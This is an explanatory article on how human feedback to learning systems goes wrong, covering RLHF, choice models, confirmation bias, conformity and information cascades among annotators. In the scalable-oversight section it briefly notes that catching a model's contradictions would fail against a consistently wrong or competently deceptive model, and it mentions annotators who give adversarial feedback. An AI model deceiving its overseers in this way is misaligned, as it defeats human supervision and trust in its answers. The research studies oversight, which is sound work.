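# Biased human feedback to learning systems and the credibility of its sources

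## How people teach learning systems, and what makes a teacher biased

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from people. Someone marks an email as spam, guides a robot arm through a movement, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the system adjusts to fit. *Human feedback* is anything a person supplies for a system to learn from. The *source* of feedback is the person, or the identifiable group of people, it comes from. Engineers rely on human feedback mostly when they cannot write down the goal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car on a busy street. Nobody has a good formula for success in either case, though most people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it.

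People judge imperfectly, and some of their errors are consistently in the same direction. A system can then learn the wrong goal, and more feedback of the same kind reinforces the mistake. Researchers who work on biased feedback therefore study both how people's judgements go wrong and how much weight, if any, a system should give to feedback from a given source.

### Forms of feedback

A *label* puts an item into a category, as when a moderator marks a comment as abusive. A *rating* gives a single output a number. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for programs that write text, gives the example of a translation from Portuguese rated 0.7. The original sentence praises Portuguese food as the best in the world, but the translation reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The translation looks fairly good to someone who sees only the rating. The survey also shows a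 more detailed evaluation, in which someone marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error.

In a *demonstration*, a person does the task and the system imitates them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot whose new owners show it where they keep things. Learning methods generally assume that the demonstrator acts optimally by their own standards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. The assumption is strong because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

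In *action advice*, the teacher tells the system what to do without carrying out the task. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses this difference to distinguish advice from demonstration. One of its examples of advice is a plan for operating a computer: "Click start, point to search, and then click for files or folders."

A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. In an example from *Bridging the Gap*, an annotator compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One opens with people making the trip and the other with the fact that the moon is a satellite, and the annotator prefers the first. Metz and colleagues call comparisons a very limited way to give feedback, and a bare "A is better" does leave out the reason. Comparisons still dominate the training of language models, probably because people find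 it easier to rank two texts than to score one.

The idea of teaching a machine in this way goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed an "advice taker", a program people could improve "merely by making statements to it". Systems of the 2000s learned from scores a trainer gave them as they worked, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a later form of the idea.

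### RLHF in three steps

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

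1. Engineers start with a language model that can only continue text, and train it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, most of them written by people. The feedback here consists of demonstrations.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts (33,000 in the InstructGPT paper), and annotators say which answers they prefer. From these comparisons the engineers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one.
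3. The language model answers prompts again, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. This time the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates what people want and hard optimisation finds its flaws.

In step 3, only the reward model scores the answers. It has learned whatever the annotators' judgements had in common, sound or not, and applies that to every answer.

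Leading developers have since added other kinds of training alongside RLHF. For mathematics and code, they use rewards that a program can check. Lambert describes RLHF as the method for shaping the style of answers and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers thus rely on human judgement mostly where they cannot check it automatically.

### The choice model

To turn comparisons into scores, engineers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is

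P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs and β, the *rationality parameter*, is a number from zero upwards. Only the difference between the scores counts. If A scores one point more than B and β is 1, a person picks A about 73% of the time. Raise β to 5 and the figure is 99%. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the better option, the two extremes that *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses to explain the parameter. In words, β is how reliably people choose the higher-scoring option. (Papers on RLHF also write β for the strength of the penalty in step 3, which is a different quantity.)

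The formula is crude, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends it with the modest claim that it captures how people err more when two options are close in value. With β at 1 and a gap of 0.2 points, the formula predicts that people choose the better option 55% of the time.

Most reward models leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. This does no harm with a single annotator, because the formula contains only the product of β and the score difference. Doubling β and halving every score gives identical predictions, so no number of comparisons could determine β separately from the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the data could even in principle distinguish two explanations. β is not identifiable unless some scores are known in advance. The same difficulty appears in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback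 for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which gives each person a separate β. Its procedure first recovers only the product of β and the person's preferences, and then needs further answers from that person to separate them.

Using one β for everyone assumes that a careful expert and a hurried beginner are equally reliable, and that each is as reliable on a question about drug doses as on a question about jokes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a single β treats every departure from the true scores as uniform random error, when real departures are often systematic.

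Their objection can go further. Because β is never negative, the formula always gives the better option at least an even chance. If annotators prefer the worse of two answers three times out of four, no value of β describes them, and the only way to fit the data is to give the worse answer the higher score. Horter and colleagues simulated this case by training models on data in which a biased answer beat the correct one three to one, with β fixed at values from 0.1 to 1. On the larger of their two test sets, every model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time.

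Christiano and colleagues, in the 2017 paper that researchers usually cite as the start of modern RLHF, also allowed for careless annotators but not for biased ones. They assumed that annotators follow their preference formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random, which favours neither side.

### Noise, bias, disagreement and deception

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one summary of a news story and 40% prefer another. The split could have at least four causes.

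When annotators give different feedback on the same output, the cause could be *noise*, which is error that is independent from one judgement to the next, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread line. It could also be *bias*, which is error that leans the same way each time. For instance, people who compare chatbot answers tend to favour assertive ones over factual ones, because they notice confidence at once but would have to look up the facts. The annotators could also honestly disagree without anyone making a mistake, as when some readers want a shorter summary. Or some of them could be *adversarial sources*, who give wrong feedback to change what the system learns.

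A split among annotators doesn't show whether each person wavers or people have settled preferences that differ. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator a probability of preferring the first summary, and a survey estimates the average of these probabilities over the whole population. That average is 60% if every person picks the first summary six times in ten, but also if six people in ten always pick it and the rest never do. Asking the same people again would separate these cases. People who waver would repeat their own answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and people with settled preferences would repeat it every time.

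Asking an annotator the same question again does not expose bias, because a biased annotator is consistent too. Detecting bias requires an outside standard, such as a correct answer or a judge who does not share the bias. Deception is even harder to detect, since a capable adversary can imitate a careless annotator or someone who honestly disagrees.

The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, and researchers comparing summaries in an earlier OpenAI project agreed about as often. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement was error and how much was taste. In a still earlier project, which is a little more informative, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Chance would give 25%.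 The two groups seem to have applied different standards, although carelessness among the annotators would also lower the figure.

### Why numbers cure noise and not bias

The difference between noise and bias matters most when someone proposes to fix bad data by collecting more of it. If annotators each answer two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, *aggregation* (combining several people's judgements of the same item into one) works well. A majority vote of 11 such annotators is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. With 1,001 annotators, the expected number of correct votes is about 601, with a standard deviation of 15.5, and a majority needs only 501. The majority is therefore wrong on fewer than one question in ten billion.

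Suppose instead that the 1,001 annotators share their errors, so that all of them believe the same wrong thing on 40% of the questions and all are right on the rest. Each annotator is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now also right only 60% of the time, however many annotators there are.

Real crowds fall in between. Suppose each annotator has a 75% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but only a 25% chance on the other 30%, which involve a common misconception. Individual accuracy is again 60%. As the crowd grows, its majority becomes nearly certain to be right on the ordinary questions and nearly certain to be wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 70%.

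*Judging with Confidence* states that the variance of an average of m independent labels shrinks in proportion to 1/m. However, the average converges to the opinion of the population the annotators come from, which may not be true.

Judging data quality by how often annotators agree can therefore mislead. Two annotators agree on a question only 52% of the time in the crowd with independent errors, but always agree in the crowd with fully shared errors. A manager who judged the two datasets by agreement would discard the one that can yield nearly perfect answers and keep the one limited to 60% accuracy.

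### Whose credibility matters

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) attribute poor trust in systems that learn from human experts mainly to biases in the experts and the data. These biases include confirmation bias (seeking and believing what agrees with one's existing beliefs), conformity (shifting one's judgement towards that of others), the halo effect (letting one overall impression influence separate ratings), and attribution, affinity, racial and gender bias. They add that an adversary can manipulate such a system by giving it incorrect advice, and conclude that the system must model the credibility of its experts.

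This position paper names the biases but does not measure them. Its conclusion is stronger for some of the problems it lists than for others. A system benefits from learning to give less weight to an adversary, or to annotators who have a bias that others lack. But when all annotators share the error, as in the crowd stuck at 60%, they all deserve the same weight, so reweighting them changes nothing.

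The demand that a learning system judge the advice it receives is much older than RLHF. Najar and Chetouani summarise a general framework for advice-taking programs that Hayes-Roth and colleagues published in 1980 and 1981. Its fifth and final step is "Judging the value of the advice."

Natarajan and colleagues also distinguish systems in which the AI decides, which they call human-in-the-loop, from systems in which a human decides, which they call AI-in-the-loop. Their example of a human-in-the-loop system is a video recommender. People may correct it as allies or feed it malicious content as adversaries, but in either case the system weighs the input and chooses what to show. In their AI-in-the-loop example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. The physician still makes the decision.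 She may keep the prescription because relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or she may change it if she didn't know about the diabetes until the warning.

When the AI makes the decision, the credibility of its human teachers is crucial because it can act on bad advice with no one to stop it. When the physician decides, she has to judge whether to believe the system, so its ability to explain its suggestion and the credibility of the databases and measurements behind that suggestion matter more. Her own biases can still affect this judgment, since confirmation bias may lead her to trust the system only when it agrees with her.

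The division is less clear for a language model. The credibility of its annotators matters during training, but the model's own credibility matters later, when a physician may consult it before making up her own mind. *Source credibility* is how much feedback from a given source should influence the learner. *Model credibility* is how far a trained model's outputs and reported scores should be believed.

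High source credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a believable model. If 1,001 annotators are each right only 60% of the time but make independent errors, their combined labels are almost perfect. A careful expert who supplies only a handful of comparisons may leave a reward model with too little to learn from. Reported scores can also mislead. If annotators who all make the same errors, and are right 60% of the time, label both the training data and the test, a model that learns to answer exactly as they do will score 100% while being right 60% of the time.

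## Confirmation bias in people who label and evaluate

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe what agrees with one's existing beliefs. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experimental evidence, stresses that this tendency is unwitting. People with the bias gather evidence much as a prosecutor does when deliberately building a case for guilt, but they believe they are weighing both sides.

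In a task that the psychologist Wason invented in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. They propose other triplets, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. Many people guess "successive even numbers" and then test the guess with more successive even numbers, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes every time, and these tests never reveal that the guess is wrong.

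Nickerson distinguishes the motivated form of the bias, in which people defend beliefs they care about, from the unmotivated form, which affects beliefs they have no personal stake in, such as beliefs about even numbers. Both can affect human feedback. An annotator who labels political claims may want one side to be right. An evaluator who checks a chatbot's answer about contract law probably doesn't care which answer is right, but she may start by guessing that the chatbot is right and look only for signs that it is.

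A 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross most closely resembles annotation among those Nickerson reviews. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a high socioeconomic background rated her abilities above her grade level, while the group that believed her background was low rated the same performance below grade level.

### When a prior belief is justified

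Whether a person is biased depends on how they change a belief in response to evidence, not on how strongly they held it beforehand. Nickerson explains this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An unbiased person multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change the belief.

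Suppose a moderator knows that nine in ten stories from a certain website are fabricated. A new story names its sources, which true stories do three times as often as fabricated ones. The moderator lowers the odds of fabrication from 9:1 to 3:1, or from 90% to 75%, and still labels the story as fabricated. A colleague with confirmation bias dismisses the named sources as part of the fabrication, stays at 90% and gives the same label. The learning system receives only the labels, so it has no information that one moderator took the evidence into account and the other didn't.

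Bias can be hard to identify even in an experiment that records people's beliefs before and after they see evidence. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people who believed that the death penalty deters crime, and people who doubted it, a mixed set of studies on the question. Both groups became more convinced of their initial views, and many scholars concluded that people process evidence in a biased way. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that an unbiased evaluation of the evidence could produce the same result. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that moderate views infrequently become extreme after people see mixed evidence. Disagreement that persists after annotators see the same evidence is therefore only weak evidence that they are biased.

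### Trusting a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, treat it as a close relative of confirmation bias. The two can have opposite effects. Automation bias can lead an annotator to keep a wrong pre-filled label because a computer supplied it, while confirmation bias can lead her to reject a correct one because it offends her politics. The two coincide when someone sets out to confirm that the machine is right.

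Sometimes, though, it is reasonable to defer to a machine. Suppose an evaluator who answers hard two-choice questions correctly 55% of the time on her own is checking a system that is right 75% of the time, and they disagree on one question. The system's record favours its answer by 3 to 1, while her own opinion counts against it by only 55 to 45. If their errors are independent, there is still a 71% chance that the system is right, so she should approve its answer. To overrule it, she needs a check that is right more than 75% of the time, or more than 95% of the time if the system is right 95% of the time.

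An evaluator who follows this reasoning and never finds such a check approves every answer. She is right 75% of the time but catches none of the system's errors. Training the system on her approvals rewards its wrong answers as much as its right ones. She doesn't reason badly, but her feedback reflects only the system's overall record, so it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

An evaluator is biased when they look for evidence but misread it, for instance by counting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 as support. Researchers have trouble telling this apart from sensible deference, since both end in approval.

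### Labelling statements about gun control

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021) studied the motivated form of the bias in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*. They wrote 12 statements about gun control, six expressing liberal values and six expressing conservative ones. 110 workers in the United States, recruited on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, labelled each statement as factual or opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. Fifty-seven workers leaned liberal, 42 leaned conservative and 11 were neutral. They gave 1,320 labels, and the researchers dropped 107 that read "I don't know".

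Gemalmaz and Yin cite earlier findings that gave reason to expect bias. Crowd workers rate a news statement as truer when the speaker belongs to the party they recently voted for, and they are more likely to call a statement neutral when they agree with it. In this experiment, liberals with confirmation bias would mistake liberal opinions for facts and conservative facts for opinions, and conservatives with the bias would do the reverse.

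The pattern was weak. Across all 12 statements, the correlation between workers' politics and the direction of their mistakes was −0.09, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The correlation was stronger on the statements workers most often got wrong, reaching −0.26 for the three hardest. It was statistically significant for the one, two, three and five hardest statements, but not for the four hardest. Because these sets overlap, the four significant results count as little more than one. The neutral workers also favoured conservative statements more than the conservatives did, which confirmation bias would not predict, but 11 people are too few to conclude much from.

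The answer key is debatable as well. The researchers took their factual statements from Wikipedia and their opinions from arguments on a debate site, so they count "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" as factual and "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" as opinion. Both read like empirical claims, so a worker who calls the second factual may simply disagree with the key.

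The larger contribution is a method of aggregation that tries to subtract the bias. It assumes that each label comes from the formula

P(annotator answers "factual") = exp(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

Here c is the annotator's position on a scale from liberal (0) to conservative (1), and s is the statement's position on the same scale. The true label z is 0 for a fact and 1 for an opinion. The number p runs from 0, for an annotator who goes entirely by political agreement, to 1, for one who goes entirely by the truth. Finally, a sets how reluctant everyone is to answer "factual", which the model treats as the more favourable label. With a at 2 and p at 0.5, annotators at the two ends of the scale would answer "factual" this often:

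| Statement | Liberal annotator | Conservative annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal fact | 100% | 37% |
| Liberal opinion | 37% | 14% |
| Conservative fact | 37% | 100% |
| Conservative opinion | 14% | 37% |

A crowd of only liberals would call a liberal opinion and a conservative fact "factual" equally often, so their labels could not distinguish the two. Conservative annotators do distinguish them, calling the opinion factual 14% of the time and the fact 100% of the time. The method therefore depends on having annotators who disagree politically.

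The algorithm doesn't need data on anyone's politics. It starts from rough guesses for all the unknown numbers and uses them to compute the probability that each statement is a fact. It then adjusts the numbers to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation.

Gemalmaz and Yin compared their method with seven others, including a majority vote and methods that estimate each annotator's skill. They used random samples of 20, 50 and 80 workers, and then all 110. Their method was almost always the most accurate, and its lead grew with the number of workers. They show the size of the lead in a chart but don't state it in the text. With only 12 statements, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points, so a lead that looks large could come from one or two statements.

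Simulations, each with 25 artificial annotators labelling 100 items, showed more clearly when the method helps. Its lead was largest when the annotators were strongly biased and their values were spread out or polarised. When most annotators had similar values, it only matched the best of the other methods. One of them did better when annotators gave the favourable label very readily. When annotators rarely gave that label and their values were balanced, a simple majority vote could be best.

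The simulated annotators followed the same formula that the method assumes, so the simulations don't test whether real people follow it. The formula also implausibly implies that an annotator with p = 1 never calls a fact an opinion, even through carelessness. The method therefore attributes every such mistake to a clash of values.

### Questioning a chatbot that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues studied people with no obvious stake in the answers. Their work is in *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

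Study 1 had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually right, but not always.

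People working alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its initial answers.

People scored lower than the model because they spoiled more of its answers than they corrected. The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person, and people answered correctly in 72 of them. For their total to come to 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, so they spoiled roughly 100 right answers. Confirmation bias could account for the 120 wrong answers that people failed to correct, but an unbiased person with no better evidence would have missed those too.

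Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind the corrections. In 20 of them, the model itself switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its responses. The researchers point out that this tactic would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

Study 2 gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions in similar fields. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer from a model that was again right 75% of the time, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a checklist written by the model.

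On average, people were more confident in the model's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence grew more when it was right. Their final accuracy was 73% with the checklist and 74% without it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not the claim was relevant to the question.

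One of their sample questions shows how this could happen. It asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ by one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second, and the model argues for the first. A person who looks up the opening phrase will find that it means "At the funeral, I". This seems to support the model's answer, but the phrase is in both options, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Two of the six checks that the model suggested for this question concern wording that the options share.

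Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for the results of Study 2, but not the only one. On the questions that a model gets wrong, easily found web pages may also support the wrong answer, and then even an impartial researcher would become more confident in it. Ruling this out would require comparing people who research the same questions with and without seeing the model's answer first. Recchia and colleagues did have ten people work without the model, but that is too few to settle the matter. They averaged 73%, the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

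Both models are old. The conversations in Study 1 used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Study 2 used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Catching a model in a contradiction is probably a less useful guide to how people would do today than calculating when to defer to it, since the more often a model is right, the stronger the evidence a person needs to overrule it.

The results conflict with a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on exam-style factual questions, people whose final answers were right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people whose final answers were wrong (an average of 4.5 against 5.6, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a replication). There was no such difference on reading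 comprehension questions.

Longer conversations went with more mistakes on factual questions, whereas one might expect them to do better if cross-examining the model had produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That would beat either party alone without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, and it would stop working once the model knew everything the people knew. The correlation can't prove this explanation, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

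### Remedies

The best-known remedy is to *consider the opposite*, which means asking oneself how the other answer could be true. In two experiments from 1984, Lord and colleagues found that this corrected people's judgements more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. Nickerson describes a possible reason. In one study, people gave few arguments against their own position unprompted, but could produce them when asked.

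Recchia and colleagues included this remedy in Study 1. Half of the participants read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before the conversation. They then moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the other participants. For someone who starts undecided, a shift of 1.07 means ending up 74% confident in the model's answer, and a shift of 1.60 means 83%. The smaller shift is about right for someone who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time.

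The arguments also made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%). People who read them gave slightly worse probabilities by the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. The other group scored better because its members deferred confidently to a model that was usually right. Arguments on both sides therefore seem more useful to a developer who wants to find a model's errors than to one who only wants the highest average accuracy.

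Financial incentives had little effect. In Study 1, half of the participants knew they would earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Knowing this had no significant effect, but the bonus was only indirectly tied to each question they faced. The second wave of Study 2 offered a more direct incentive of $15 for each correct answer. Among people without the checklist, accuracy was 74% in both waves, and confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. The researchers also changed other instructions between the waves, so the comparison is rough.

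Instructions meant to reduce bias have had mixed results. Gemalmaz and Yin cite a 2019 experiment by Hube and colleagues in which making annotators aware of their own bias reduced it, and a 2020 experiment by Duan and colleagues in which letting annotators with different views interact did not reduce bias. The checklist in Study 2 did not help, and it slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave. Experts judged only about 40% of its items likely to guide research well.

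*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is written for people who design labelling tasks. One of its 12 questions is whether preconceived notions could sway the annotators. Its example is an annotator who has a false idea of what a paella pan is and labels products by looking for features that match that idea. A designer who spots this risk could change the task, measure the bias or at least describe it alongside the data. The checklist leaves the choice of remedy to the designer, and thinking about the risk doesn't reduce it.

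Aggregation that models the bias doesn't require annotators to change. But Gemalmaz and Yin's method relies on annotators who lean in different directions, so it suits political labelling with a mixed crowd but offers little for checking a chatbot when every evaluator starts out believing that the chatbot is usually right.

Using language models as evaluators does not avoid the problem. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that models asked to evaluate worked solutions sometimes endorsed or rationalised flawed steps when the final answer was correct, and stopped doing so when the answer was wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's number task and found that, like people, they often proposed triplets that fitted their own guess. Instructions adapted from methods for reducing the bias in people raised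 the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%.

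## Conformity among annotators and to suggested labels

An annotator who can see that four colleagues have marked a comment as abusive may do the same, even if she would not have marked it on her own. Such conformity is especially harmful when labels are aggregated, because aggregation works only to the extent that annotators make mistakes independently.

### Learning from others and fitting in

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked groups of about eight people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Only one person in each group was a real subject, who answered second to last. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 subjects, all male college students, answered incorrectly on 37% of those trials. Students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's did so on less than 1%. About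 a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group, and about a quarter erred on eight or more of the 12 trials. Repetitions since the 1950s have found somewhat less conformity in North America but still a considerable amount, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*.

Two motives could produce this result, and Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate them. *Informational influence* leads people to accept others' answers as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* leads them to do what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The experiment repeated Asch's task with 101 students, each of whom faced 24 trials on which the others were wrong. Students made 7.1 errors on average when face to face and 5.9 when they sat behind partitions and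 answered by pressing a button. In a third version, also behind partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, and the average rose to 12.5. Following the others could only hurt the group's chances, yet seven of the 15 students in this version spontaneously mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

The errors that students still made behind the partitions seem to reflect informational influence, but many students hadn't realised that the others couldn't identify them. Like those students, a crowd worker who sees only a tally of earlier votes has little reason to fear ridicule, though she may worry that the client will reject work that differs from the majority's.

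### Telling conformity from honest agreement

To detect conformity among annotators, a researcher has to vary what they know about others' answers while keeping the item the same. Agreement alone doesn't prove conformity, because two annotators can both call a death threat abusive based on what they read in it. Shared mistakes don't prove it either, since people with a common misconception make the same errors independently.

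A comment on a news site may have a high score because it is good or because its first votes happened to be positive. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a site similar to Reddit over five months, according to MIT News. An arbitrary positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Users tended to correct arbitrary negative votes. Some of this increase came from more people voting, since users of the site tend to vote positively anyway. Paid annotators rate whatever they are assigned, so that part of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to labelling.

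### When copying is rational

In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described *information cascades*, in which sensible people can copy a mistake one after another. Suppose annotators take turns labelling a comment that is equally likely to be abusive or acceptable. Each annotator forms an opinion that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier labels but not the reasons for them.

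1. The first annotator has only her own opinion, so she gives it.
2. The second does the same. If his opinion conflicts with the first label, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he trusts himself.
3. Suppose both said "abusive" and the third annotator thinks the comment is acceptable. Each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 7:3. With two opinions on one side and one on the other, the odds are still 7:3 that the comment is abusive, so she should copy.
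4. The fourth annotator knows that the third would have said "abusive" whatever she thought, so her label gives him no new evidence. He is in the position she was in, and he copies too, as does everyone after him.

The first two annotators are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts over. A long queue of annotators therefore settles on the wrong label 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). The majority label is right about 84% of the time, which is no better than the majority of five annotators who never saw each other's labels. The majority of 101 independent annotators would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

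Copying helps the annotator who copies but hurts whoever combines the labels. An annotator who joins a cascade is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% if she follows her own opinion, so paying annotators for accuracy could encourage them to copy.

Two independent labels that agree have odds of 49:9, or about 5.4 to 1, of being right, so an annotator whose own opinion is right more than 84% of the time should still overrule them. If eight more annotators copy the first two, the odds remain 5.4 to 1, but a person who takes all ten labels for independent opinions would put them at about 4,800 to 1.

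### What happens when people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, not for agreeing with each other.

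Estimates converged when students could see the answers of others, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. The students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that helps to interpret this result:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

All three terms are average squared distances: individual error is measured between the estimates and the truth, collective error between the group's mean and the truth, and diversity between the estimates and the group's mean. Diversity fell sharply while collective error hardly changed, so the students' estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average. As in a cascade, seeing other people's answers helped individuals without making the group's mean more accurate.

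Other researchers dispute how general this is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites an earlier study in which feedback from the group improved accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the outcome depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the initial estimates are distributed.

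The evidence on labelling is less mixed. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their votes with expert labels. Some workers saw an invented tally of how ten earlier workers had voted. They chose "relevant" more often when the tally showed more votes for it, whether or not the document was relevant, though near-even tallies had little effect.

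True tallies also lowered accuracy, from 80% to 76% in one study and from 79% to 69% in a larger study of 4,500 topic-document pairs. The loss ranged from one percentage point on some medical topics to 22 points on one set of news topics.

Eickhoff traces these losses in accuracy to early wrong votes that later workers followed. Workers may also have read less carefully once they could see an answer. Rational copying can't explain the losses, because workers who weighed the earlier votes correctly would have become more accurate.

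Showing workers a tally also harmed systems trained on their labels. On news articles, a neural ranking model scored 0.28 (where 1 is a perfect ranking) after training on labels from workers who saw no tally, and 0.23 after training on labels from workers who saw one. A standard formula that needs no training scored 0.25.

### Why a hundred annotators can be worth nine

If five annotators work independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority vote is right 70% of the time, and the four copied labels the client paid for add no information.

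For partial copying, statisticians use the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent annotators who would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of annotators and ρ is the correlation between any two annotators' errors. The correlation has to be between errors because good annotators' answers correlate anyway, since they tend to be correct. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is proportional to 1/n when the judgements are independent. A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

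If the correlation ρ between annotators is 0.1, 100 annotators provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Hiring 900 more raises that effective number only from 9.2 to 9.9, and no number of annotators can raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10. Halving the correlation to 0.05 raises the effective number for the original 100 to about 17. A project that already has many annotators therefore gains more by keeping them independent than by recruiting others.

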